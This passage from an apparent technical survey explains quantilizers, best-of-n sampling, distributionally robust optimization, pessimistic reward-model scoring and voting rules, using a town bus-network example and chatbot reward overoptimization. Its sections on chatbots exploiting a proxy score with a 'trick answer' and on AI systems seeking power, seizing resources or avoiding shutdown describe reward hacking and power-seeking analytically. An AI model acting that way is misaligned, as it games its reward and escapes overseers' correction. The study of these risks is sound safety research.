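| q = 0.51 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| q = 0.05 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Maximizing (q ≤ 0.02) | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With q = 0.51, the quantilizer never gives the fair answer and rarely gives the trick one. As q falls further, the average proxy score continues to rise slowly while acceptability drops, and below about q = 0.064 the quantilizer does worse than imitation. If acceptability means the share of users who would accept an answer, a developer who could see only the proxy score would keep lowering q and satisfy fewer users.

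The KL penalty also keeps a model near its reference model, but it doesn't cap the probability of any particular answer. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two methods in one family. Penalizing the average logarithm of the probability ratios gives the KL penalty, under which each answer's probability is proportional to

D(a) × e^(U(a)/τ).

Penalizing the logarithm of the largest ratio gives a quantilizer instead. In Gans's example, the KL penalty does well at τ = 0.04, where the chatbot gives the trick answer 6% of the time and acceptability averages 0.86. But if the trick answer's proxy score rises from 0.64 to 1, the chatbot gives it 99.8% of the time at the same τ. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 still gives it 20% of the time, because its choice depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

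A chatbot that always gives the trick answer has a KL distance of only log(50), or about 3.9, from the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains more generally why a policy can have a high proxy reward but a low real reward at a moderate KL distance.

### Approximating a quantilizer with best-of-n

Developers rarely have a ranked list of everything a language model might write. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n sampling as a simpler method that works almost as well as a quantilizer. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to measure overoptimization.

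Best-of-n has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n × D(a). By the same proof as before, the expected hidden cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution.

Best-of-n selects less effectively for the same bound. With n = 10, all the samples miss the top tenth of the base distribution 35% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always chooses from that tenth. This randomness in sampling can make best-of-n slightly safer. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 gives the trick answer 18% of the time, compared with 20% for the quantilizer, and its average acceptability is 0.81, compared with 0.80. A developer who wants something closer to a quantilizer can draw 1,000 answers and pick at random among the best 100.

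The bound becomes useless when n is large. Gao and colleagues used n as large as 60,000, where the bound means only that the hidden cost could be up to 60,000 times the base distribution's. In the three-answer example, average acceptability is highest at n = 4, where it is 0.84. It falls to 0.47 at n = 100, where the trick answer is chosen 87% of the time.

### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

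Embedded Agency compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The method is safe only if someone has a set of mostly good options to draw from. A council could draw from the plans that experienced planners would draft, or from the networks that similar towns have built. AI developers could draw from recorded human behavior or from the reference model.

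A learned imitation of human behavior may be unreliable in situations its training data didn't cover. "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" therefore proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This protects against gaps in the training data, but not against harmful human habits that the imitator copies accurately.

Suppose 30% of the plans that planners draft neglect the residents of the side streets. The bound is the smaller of 100% and the base rate divided by q:

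| Neglectful plans in the base distribution | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.25 | Limit at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

At q = 0.25, the bound allows the chance that the council chooses a neglectful plan to rise from 30% to 100%. This would happen if neglectful plans scored highest, which is likely if most survey respondents live on the main roads. If neglect were unrelated to the score, the chance would stay at 30%.

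The same thing could happen in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-admissions chatbot, where most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the reference model left the grant out of 30% of its answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 might never mention it. Quantilizing limits harms that are rare in the base distribution, but harms to a minority that people routinely overlook are common there. The council could first remove the neglectful plans from the base distribution, but it would need a separate rule for recognizing them.

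### Repeated choices

Quantilizing each decision separately can undo the protection that quantilizing is meant to provide. As *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* points out, a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile policy. If every decision can double an action's probability, ten decisions can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by 1,024.

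Suppose the town must cut some bus service every year, and each year the planners are equally likely to propose cuts on the side streets or in the hills. Residents can cope with a few cuts, but not with ten in a row in the same place. If the council picked at random from the planners' proposals, the side streets would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing service ten years running. If side-street cuts always score slightly higher, a council that quantilizes every year with q = 0.5 will choose them every time. If it instead quantilized once over complete ten-year plans with q = 0.5, the chance of ten side-street cuts in a row would be at most 2 in 1,024.

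*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by adding an unknown penalty to the reward. It gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. To capture the harm in the bus example, the model would also have to track how many cuts each area had already had, because the tenth cut does more damage than the first.

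### Whether a quantilizer is a maximizer with a word limit

Critics can argue that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer limited to short instructions. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, and q is 1/1,024. In a numbered list of random programs, one of the first few thousand will almost certainly be good enough for the quantilizer to choose. That program's number takes little more than 10 bits to write, so a maximizer limited to slightly longer instructions can do at least as well. Conversely, a program that takes 10 bits to describe makes up roughly 1/1,024 of the base distribution, so the quantilizer can find it too. A length limit isn't much of a safeguard, because a short program can start a far more powerful one.

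The objection works against a base distribution of random programs, but is much weaker when the base distribution consists of things people do. "Build a powerful maximizer and let it decide" is a short instruction, but a town planner might follow it only once in a million cases, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would follow it at most once in 100,000. MIRI makes the related point that building a maximizer can be a very effective way to reach a threshold, but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize.

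The equivalence also applies to scores, not hidden costs. A maximizer with a word limit takes the highest-scoring strategy it can describe, which may be the one with the largest error, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random among many strategies.

### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting how much an AI system optimizes when it acts would significantly reduce its performance, because the limits would restrict all of its planning, and that the benefits probably wouldn't justify this loss.

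In the earlier example of 100 plans with bell-curve errors, drawing at random from the top tenth gives an average true value of about 1.2, compared with 1.77 for the highest-scoring plan. The council would lose about a third of the value by guarding against a danger that is absent in this example.

Quantilizing gives up even more value when good actions are rare, because the limit on the probability of rare harms also limits the probability of rare successes. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. If its imitation of a human player solves a puzzle once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will solve it at most once in 100,000 attempts. Similarly, a council that draws on planners' usual drafts will seldom find an unusual network that serves both the main roads and the side streets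 well.

Taylor suggested reducing the drawback by limiting a system's impact only within a specified domain, but this requires knowing which domain is dangerous. Without that knowledge, quantilizing is most useful when the base distribution contains plenty of good actions and serious failures are rare, as in the three-answer example, where moderate selection raised acceptability from 0.74 to 0.88.

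### Whether quantilizers seek power

Some AI safety researchers worry that capable systems will seek power, for example by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because power is useful for most goals. Some hope that satisficers and quantilizers would have less reason to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that the tendency doesn't depend on maximizing.

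In their simplest example, a Pac-Man player can be killed by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 and equal base probabilities behaves the same way.

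The general theorem covers larger sets of outcomes. If the set of outcomes that require power contains n copies of the set that don't, then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favor the first set as favor the second. This holds for every rule that depends only on expected utilities.

The proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Averaged over the six cases, the maximizer, the satisficer and the quantilizer all survive two-thirds of the time, as does a player who picks an outcome at random. If power-seeking plans are rare in the base distribution, the 1/q bound still limits how often a quantilizer chooses them. Turner and Tadepalli stress that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power. The theorem counts all rearrangements of a utility function equally,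 whereas developers choose goals deliberately.

A base distribution can still look safer than it is if most of its plans achieve nothing. Suppose only 1% of plans do anything useful, and 10% of those involve seizing resources. Plans that seize resources then make up 0.1% of the total, so with q = 0.5 the limit appears to be 0.2%. But operators will probably discard useless plans and draw again until they get one that works. This in effect gives them a base distribution in which 10% of plans seize resources, and the limit becomes 20%.

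## Planning for the worst plausible preferences

While quantilizers limit which actions a chooser takes, worst-case methods start from what people might want. The chooser decides which preferences are plausible, works out how badly each option could do under them, and picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin chooses the option x with the largest value of

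min over s in S of V(x, s),

where S is the set of values the chooser considers possible. Social choice theorists use the same name for judging an option by its worst-off person, but here the rule looks for the worst hypothesis about the town. It compares averages of 58 for network A and 66 for network B, and chooses B. A survey that ruled out s = 0.40 would reverse the choice.

Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest value of

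max over s in S of [max over y of V(y, s) − V(x, s)].

The bracket is the regret, or the shortfall from whichever option y would have been best.

| Minority share | Average under A | Average under B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82 | 69 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 67.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 58 | 66 | 8 | 0 |
| **Worst case** | 58 | 66 | 8 | 13 |

Minimax regret therefore picks A. Neither rule uses probabilities, so maximin would still pick B even if the council thought there was only a one in a million chance that s was 0.40.

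A chooser may also be uncertain about people's utilities. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, consider a system that has only bounds on its users' utilities. Suppose the council knew that s was 0.25 but only that B was worth between 40 and 80 to each minority member. B's average would be between 62.5 and 72.5, against 70 for A, so A's largest regret would be 2.5 and B's 7.5. If further questions raised the lower bound to 64, B's largest regret would drop to 1.5, below A's 2.5, and the council would choose B. Hyafil and Boutilier think minimax regret is the most natural rule for a chooser without probabilities.

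But minimax regret can be less cautious than trusting the point estimate. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of choosing where to put a delivery hub when the customers' locations are uncertain. The hub that minimized maximum regret had higher costs than the hub chosen from the prediction alone, both when the prediction was right and in the worst case for every size of error. The same can happen to the council. If its estimate were 0.30 and the possible values still ran from 0.10 to 0.40, B would be better at the estimate, by 67 to 66, and better in the worst case. Minimax regret would still choose A because of how well A does if the minority is very small.

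The rule's choice also depends on which options are available. Suppose a planner adds network D, which is worth 55 to each majority member and 100 to each minority member. If s is 0.40, D's average is 73, which raises A's largest regret to 15. B's largest regret stays at 13 and D's is 22.5, so adding D makes the council switch from A to B, even though it wouldn't build D.

### Distributionally robust optimization

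Maximin treats every hypothesis in S alike, while a point estimate ignores all but one. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) covers the ground between them. It chooses the x with the largest value of

min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[u(x)],

where u(x) is the utility of option x and 𝒫 is the *ambiguity set*, the collection of probability distributions that the chooser wants to guard against. Usually 𝒫 contains every distribution within some distance r, called the radius, of the estimated one.

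In the bus example, P can be the distribution of residents between the two groups, so E_P[u(x)] is the town's average utility. With the distance defined as the error in s, the worst case for both networks is a minority share of 0.25 + r. The guaranteed averages are then

70 − 80r for A and 67.5 − 10r for B.

They are equal when r is 2.5/70, or about 0.036. The council should choose A if it allows for a smaller error and B if it allows for a larger one. At r = 0, DRO is the same as maximizing on the point estimate. At r = 0.15, it gives the same worst cases as maximin, 58 and 66.

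The council could instead put the ambiguity set around its own beliefs about s, the probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A common measure of the distance between two such distributions is the *Wasserstein distance*. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. Moving beliefs a distance r can raise the mean of s by at most r, and average utility depends only on that mean, so the formulas and the switching point are the same.

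*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes other standard ambiguity sets. Some use the KL divergence, the measure used in the KL penalty. Others, called *moment* sets, restrict features such as the mean or variance. A moment set that fixed the mean of s at 0.25 would give the council no protection, because every distribution in it gives A an expected average of 70.

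### How large to make the ambiguity set

An ambiguity set that is too small gives little protection, and one that is too large makes the chooser give up a lot to avoid unlikely errors. One approach is to use the radius that would contain the true distribution with a chosen level of confidence. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, do this with the KL divergence, for which the radius is approximately

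c / (2N).

N is the number of observations, and c comes from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution. For two groups and 95% confidence, c is 3.84.

Suppose the council surveys 100 residents and a quarter of them belong to the minority. The ambiguity set then includes minority shares up to about 0.34, where A averages 63.0 and B averages 66.6, so the council chooses B. If it surveys 1,000 residents and finds the same share, the upper limit falls to about 0.28, where A averages 67.8 and B averages 67.2, so it chooses A. The choice switches from B to A at about 580 residents, or at about 1,000 if the council wants 99% confidence.

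This method gives a wider margin where data are scarce. Blesch and Eisenhauer apply it to the maintenance of a real bus fleet, where the manager doesn't know how far each bus will travel next month. The data contain more than 1,150 observations of buses with under 50,000 miles on the engine, but only about 220 of buses with over 300,000. Other things being equal, the margin's radius is therefore about five times larger for the high-mileage buses. A planner could likewise use a wider margin for groups that surveys rarely reach.

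But the choice between 95% and 99% is still arbitrary. Blesch and Eisenhauer solve this by comparing whole procedures before seeing any data. In their example, a player draws 50 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and then guesses the share of black balls. The player is paid 1 minus the squared error. The guess is a weighted average of the share in the sample and one half. Giving the sample about 87% of the weight maximizes the expected payment in the worst case. A player who thinks every share is equally likely should give it about 96%. So even someone who cares only about the worst case should mostly follow the data. Blesch and Eisenhauer add that guarding against every conceivable distribution can be a bad policy, because another procedure may do at least as well in every case and better in some.

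Researchers have other ways to set the radius. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that a radius based on finite-sample guarantees can make the set too conservative, and that testing different radii on held-out data adapts better to the problem. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also lets the chooser treat the radius as a design setting that trades protection against performance.

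A radius that leads to good decisions may be too small to cover the plausible cases. Kurtz and van Parys tested worst-case planning on the problem of choosing among 50 items of uncertain cost to reach a required total weight. The radii that best balanced average and worst-case cost were so small that the set of costs planned for contained none of the test data and none of the data used to build it. The worst-case guarantee therefore applied to none of the test cases.

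No radius of this kind corrects for a survey that misses people. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) warns that a set based on divergences such as KL may never contain the true distribution. If nobody surveyed works nights, any distribution that includes night workers is at an infinite KL divergence from the sample, so the council would not guard against harming them however large it made the radius. A Wasserstein set can include them, but only if the council already knows such a group might exist.

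### Choosing a radius or choosing a threshold

A DRO council chooses how much error to allow for and picks the option with the best guaranteed value, while a robust satisficer chooses the value it needs and picks the option that still reaches that value under the largest error. With an estimate of 0.25, robust satisficing switches from B to A when the threshold rises above about 67.14. DRO switches at an error of 0.036, where both networks have that same guaranteed value.

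The option that tolerates the largest error, h, at threshold t is also the best DRO choice at radius h. Call this option x, and suppose another option y had a higher guaranteed value at error h. That value would be above t. As long as guaranteed values change smoothly with the size of the error, y would still reach t at a slightly larger error, so x would not tolerate the most. For example, a council that allows for an error of 0.10 chooses B and is guaranteed 66.5. A council that needs 66.5 also chooses B, which tolerates an error of 0.10.

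*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) proves a similar result for info-gap theory, Ben-Haim's version of robust satisficing. Under mild conditions, the info-gap choice also has the best worst-case expected value over a particular set of distributions.

The two methods can still respond differently to new information. Suppose a better survey lowers the estimate of s to 0.05, where A averages 86 and B 69.5. A satisficing council that needs 66.5 would still choose B, as it would for any estimate between 0 and 0.25, because B averages at least 66.5 until s passes 0.35 and A only until s passes about 0.29. A DRO council with a radius of 0.10 would switch to A, which guarantees 78 against 68.5 for B. The first council could avoid the problem by setting its threshold at 95% of the best estimated average. The threshold would then be 81.7, which rules out B.

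A chooser can also combine ambiguity sets with chance satisficing by limiting the probability of failure under the worst distribution in the set. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) compares two ways to do this within a fixed budget. One fixes the set's radius and minimizes the probability of failure, and the other fixes the acceptable probability of failure and maximizes the radius. Maximizing the radius was easier to compute and gave slightly more reliable results on new data.

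### When satisficing and DRO give different answers

The version of robust satisficing used in operations research minimizes fragility, which is how fast an option's guarantee falls below the threshold as the error grows. Whether this version also matches distributionally robust optimization (DRO) depends on the options available.

Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, prove that it does for a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer will pay. The seller has an estimated distribution of buyers' valuations and can draw the price at random. A DRO seller maximizes the worst expected revenue within a Wasserstein radius r, while a satisficing seller sets a revenue target and minimizes fragility. The two use exactly the same random prices when

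target = worst-case revenue at radius r + fragility × r.

If the estimated valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1, a radius of about 0.031 gives a worst-case revenue of $0.20 and a fragility of about 1.04, so the matching target is about $0.23. If the estimate were exactly right, the best possible revenue would be $0.25.

The result depends on using the matching target. Ma and colleagues also consider a seller who sets the target at the worst-case revenue, $0.20. A buyer who values the product at $0.25 then has a 31% chance of getting it from the satisficing seller and no chance of getting it from the DRO seller. In simulations, the satisficing seller earned more when the target was high and most buyers had low valuations. Otherwise, the DRO seller generally did better.

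Kurtz and van Parys show that a satisficer can pick an option that DRO would not pick at any radius. In their example, three options have worst-case costs of 2r, 1 + r and about 0.5 + 1.77r at radius r. The third option never has the lowest worst-case cost. But if the chooser will accept a cost of at most 0.5 when the estimate is right, the second option is ruled out, and the satisficer picks the third because it has a lower fragility than the first. A chooser who maximized the tolerated error would take the first option, which is the best DRO choice at small radii.

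A similar case arises in the bus town if a planner proposes network E, worth 78 to each majority member and 38 to each minority member. Suppose the council sets a threshold of 68.

| Option | Guaranteed average at error r | Fragility at a threshold of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 − 80r | 77 |
| B | 67.5 − 10r | Fails at the estimate |
| E | 68 − 40r | 40 |
| Lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B | 68 − 24r | 24 |

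Without the lottery, the council would choose E because it has the lowest fragility. But A guarantees more than E for errors below 0.05, and B guarantees more than E for errors above about 0.017, so E is never the best DRO choice.

If the council can use lotteries, it will choose the lottery in the table instead of E. This lottery is one of the best DRO choices at a radius of about 0.036, where it guarantees the same 67.14 as A and B. It also satisfies Ma and colleagues' formula, since 67.14 + 24 × 0.036 is about 68.

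The difference is whether the chooser can blend options. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, if blending is possible and costs behave smoothly enough, at least one option with the lowest fragility is also the best DRO choice at some radius. The seller can blend prices by randomizing. A town can toss a coin between two bus networks, but it might reasonably refuse, and then minimizing fragility can lead it to choose E.

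The two methods can also choose differently when options tie on fragility. In another of Kurtz and van Parys's examples, every option gets worse at the same rate as the error grows, so all the options that meet the target at the estimate have the same fragility, but only one has the lowest worst-case cost. A satisficer can match DRO here by using worst-case cost to break the tie.

### When nobody can defend a radius

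For many machine learning predictions, nobody can calculate a useful limit on the error. The predictions are usually accurate, but the only errors that developers can rule out are enormous. Kurtz and van Parys propose comparing an option with the best DRO choice at every radius at once. An option's *adversarial regret* at radius r is

(best guaranteed value at r) − (the option's guaranteed value at r).

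The simplest form of their method picks the option whose largest adversarial regret, over all the radii considered, is smallest.

For radii from 0 to 0.15, B's largest adversarial regret is 2.5 points, which occurs when the estimate is exactly right. A's is 8 points, at an error of 0.15. The method therefore chooses B, while ordinary minimax regret chooses A. The choices differ because adversarial regret counts only errors that make the outcome worse than expected, so it leaves out the 13 points that B would lose if the minority were only a tenth of the town, which ordinary regret includes.

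In the purchasing experiment, the method balanced average and worst-case cost better than DRO, satisficing or ordinary regret when costs followed a bell curve. When a few costs were extremely high, some versions of the method had larger worst-case costs than most of the alternatives. The council would still have to decide which radii to consider. If it considered only errors up to 0.05, A's largest adversarial regret would be 1 point and A would win.

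### Pessimistic scores for AI answers

AI developers can apply worst-case planning to reward models by training several instead of one and treating the spread of their scores as a sign of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to combine these scores into a single pessimistic one.

Let p be the distribution of the reward models' scores r for an answer. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the answer look as bad as possible, but has to pay β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is

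min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p)}.

This is DRO with a price on distance instead of a fixed radius. To solve it, set the derivative with respect to each score's probability to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1. The adversary's best choice is

Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

It therefore shifts probability toward low scores, and does so more strongly when β is small. Under this Q, the logarithm of Q(r)/p(r) is −r/β − log Z. Substituting that into the KL term cancels the average score and leaves

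pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution outweighs any gain to the adversary, so the formula gives the mean score. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm, so the formula gives the minimum.

Suppose ten reward models score an answer, with eight giving it 1 and two giving it −3. The mean is 0.2 and the minimum is −3. At β = 1, the pessimistic reward is

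−log(0.8 × e^(−1) + 0.2 × e^3) ≈ −1.46.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 93% | −1.46 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | −2.84 |
| Near zero | 100% | −3.00 |

If all ten models scored a second answer 0, a developer using the mean would prefer the first answer, but one using the pessimistic reward would prefer the second whenever β was below about 7.1.

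For scores that follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to

mean − variance / (2β),

which is the variance penalty for a risk-averse chooser, with 1/β as the aversion to risk. This shortcut fits the ten models poorly because their scores form two clusters. The variance is 2.56, so at β = 1 the shortcut gives −1.08, which is not pessimistic enough. At β = 0.1 it gives −12.6, far below the score that any of the models gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small collections of models, because a few scores reveal little about a distribution's shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

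The pessimistic formula comes from assuming an adversary, and uncertainty alone does not justify it. The assumption makes sense when training a chatbot because optimization favors answers that the reward models overrate. But Hahami and colleagues also derive a reward from a Bayesian model in which an answer's chance of being "optimal" rises exponentially with its score. That reward, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], *raises* uncertain scores. At β = 1, the ten models' answer would get about 0.78.

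The adversary can only reweight the scores the reward models gave. If all ten models overrate an answer at 1, its pessimistic reward is 1 at every β.

### Mistaken models or a dissenting minority

The two low scores could have several explanations. Those two reward models could be wrong and the answer worth 1 to everyone, in which case the pessimistic reward makes the developer reject a good answer. The other eight could be wrong and the answer worth −3 to everyone. Or all ten could be right, because each was trained on the judgments of a different tenth of the users, and the answer is worth 1 to 80% of users and −3 to the other 20%. The formula gives −1.46 in every case, because it uses only the scores and how often each occurs.

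If all ten models are right, the spread between them reflects disagreement among users rather than estimation uncertainty, and the average utility is exactly 0.2. Scoring the answer at −1.46 is then a moral decision to give a fifth of the users 93% of the weight. A developer might have good reasons for that decision, but doubt about the reward models, the usual basis for choosing β, isn't one of them.

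Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks uncertainty from lack of knowledge. A developer could check this by collecting new judgments from the same users and retraining the models. Low scores caused by chance errors would tend to disappear or move to other models, while a real objection would keep coming from the same people.

If the developer instead trains all ten models on the same pooled judgments, each model averages the minority's objections with the majority's judgments. All ten may then give a score of about 0.2 to an answer that a fifth of users strongly dislike, so the pessimistic reward would also be about 0.2.

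## Voting rules for uncertain preferences

Worst-case methods can give a few pessimistic hypotheses almost all the influence over a choice. An alternative is to treat every hypothesis about the collective preference as a voter and count the votes. Voting theory also covers cases where the voters are real people but the chooser has seen only part of their ballots, or must pick a voting rule before anyone votes.

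### Hypotheses as voters

In plurality voting, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose each of the council's three hypotheses counts as a vote, weighted by its probability, for whichever network would have the higher average if it were true. Network A would be better if s were 0.10 or 0.25, so it beats B by 3/4 to 1/4. Plurality therefore picks the option most likely to be best.

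In approval voting, people can vote for as many options as they like. If each hypothesis counts as a vote for every network that would reach the threshold, the winner is the network most likely to reach it, so approval voting is the same as chance satisficing. At a threshold of 60, B wins by 1 to 3/4.

Mogensen and Thorstad use this analogy to defend robust satisficing. They consider choosers who can't assign probabilities to the hypotheses, so each voter in their analogy is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, and all voters have equal weight. Plurality voting among these distributions is the *domain criterion*, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966. In the bus example, A has the higher expected average under about 71% of the ways to divide probability among the three values of s, so it wins under Starr's rule too.

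Their main argument for approval voting is that plurality voting can split votes between similar options. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and each gets 30%, the tax-only policy wins. Most people who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other, so approval voting avoids this.

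The same thing could happen to the council. Suppose planners draw up four timetables for A, and the council thinks each is equally likely to suit residents best, by half a point. Each version of A then has only a 3/16 chance of being the best option, so B wins the plurality vote with 1/4. Under approval voting, the council still picks B at a threshold of 60 and a version of A at 68. Mogensen and Thorstad stress that planners can divide any policy into endless variants, so a choice shouldn't depend on how finely they divide it.

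They express this as a condition called Sen's α, after the economist Amartya Sen, which requires a winning option to still win if some of the other options drop out. Approval voting meets the condition if the threshold is fixed, but can violate it if "good enough" means small regret. For example, with a regret limit of 10 points, A beats B. But adding network D from the minimax-regret example pushes A's regret above the limit at s = 0.40, and all three networks then tie at 3/4.

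### Whether the analogy supports satisficing

The argument gives a good reason to prefer approval to plurality, but maximizing expected utility corresponds to a different system, in which each voter scores every option and the highest average score wins. Adding timetables for A can't make B win under this system, because one option's score doesn't depend on which others are available. Maximin meets Sen's condition for the same reason. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that some voting method without a threshold may be better than approval, and they regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defense.

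Other standard arguments for approval voting help less. One is that it discourages dishonest voting, which isn't a concern when the voters are hypotheses. Another is that it tends to elect an option that would beat every rival in a two-way majority vote. But in the bus example, approval voting with a threshold of 60 elects B, even though A would beat B by 3/4 to 1/4.

The threshold also determines which hypotheses affect the result. If every option would pass under a hypothesis, or none would, that hypothesis favors nobody.

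| Threshold | Pass if s = 0.10 | Pass if s = 0.25 | Pass if s = 0.40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | A and B | A and B | A and B | Tie |
| 60 | A and B | A and B | B | B |
| 68 | A and B | A | Neither | A |
| 75 | A | Neither | Neither | A |

At each of the three higher thresholds, a single value of s determines the choice. At a threshold of 68, B's 8-point advantage over A if s is 0.40 has no effect, because both networks would score below the threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad object to worst-case rules because one or two extreme hypotheses can outweigh all the others, but approval voting can have the same fault when there are only a few hypotheses.

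Plurality and approval voting both ignore how much better one option is than another, and these differences can add up over several decisions. Suppose the council thinks that residents care most about speed, frequency or fares, with a probability of 1/3 each. In each of three decisions, it can keep a service worth 60 under every hypothesis or switch to one worth 61 under two hypotheses and 57 under the third. A different hypothesis gives the low value each time. Each switch has a 2/3 chance of being an improvement, so plurality voting switches all three times. The new services are then worth a total of 179 under every hypothesis, compared with 180 for the old ones. Approval voting keeps the old services if the approval threshold is 60, but also switches all three times if it is 61.

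In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a similar objection about people who are unsure which moral theory is right. If they avoid comparing values between theories, for instance by using Borda count, they can make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory they find plausible.

### Picking a winner from incomplete ballots

Ranking a long list of options is a lot of work for human voters, so a council may have only partial rankings. A *necessary winner* is an option that would win however the missing preferences were filled in, and a *possible winner* is one that would win for at least one way of filling them in. Often there are many possible winners but no necessary one, so the council still doesn't know which option to choose.

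In *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, Lu and Boutilier propose using minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's largest possible regret is the most points, under the voting rule, by which it could trail the winner once the missing preferences were filled in.

In an example adapted from theirs, five residents are choosing where a new bus should go, and a destination gets a point from each resident who ranks it in their top two. One resident's top two are the station and the hospital, and another's are the hospital and the market. The other three have said only that they prefer the station to the park and the market to the school, and that they like the hospital least.

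| Destination | Fewest points | Most points | Largest regret | Could it win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Station | 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Market | 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| School | 0 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Park | 0 | 3 | 4 | No |

Each of the last three residents must have the station or the market in their top two. These two therefore get at least 5 points in total, so one of them gets at least 3 and the hospital can't win. But if the council chose the station, it might learn that all three residents' top two were the market and the school, which would leave the station 3 points behind the market. The hospital can't be more than 2 points behind the winner, so it is the minimax-regret choice.

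Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, don't see a problem with choosing an option that can't win. They add that a chooser who insists on a possible winner can take the one with the smallest maximum regret. In this example, though, the council would pick the destination that three of the five residents like least. A rule that awards points only for the top two places treats third and last place alike. Minimax regret can't correct for this because it only protects against missing information about the scores that the rule assigns.

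The same method can also find an attractive compromise. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, describe four voters who have different first choices but share a second choice. First place earns 3 points, last place earns 0 and the three places in between earn 1 each. The shared second choice is certain to get 4 points, while any of the first choices might get only 3. The second choice has the highest guaranteed score, even though one of the others always gets at least 5.

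### Deciding what to ask next

Minimax regret can also guide which questions to ask voters next. Lu and Boutilier's procedure finds the current best choice and the rival that could beat it by the most, then looks for the voter and question most likely to narrow that gap. They tested it with Borda scoring on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from a 2002 Dublin election with 12 candidates. The table gives the average number of two-way comparisons each voter had to make before the winner was certain.

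| Data | Lu and Boutilier's procedure | Random questions | Sorting every full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 11.8 | 20.6 | 25 |
| Dublin | 18.6 | 31.2 | 33 |

A council that would accept a nearly optimal choice can stop asking voters questions much earlier. On the Dublin ballots, the procedure cut the maximum regret to 18% of its starting value after about 6 questions per voter, compared with 24 for random questions. However, these ballots came only from the 3,662 of 43,942 voters who ranked every candidate, and the rest may have had less definite preferences.

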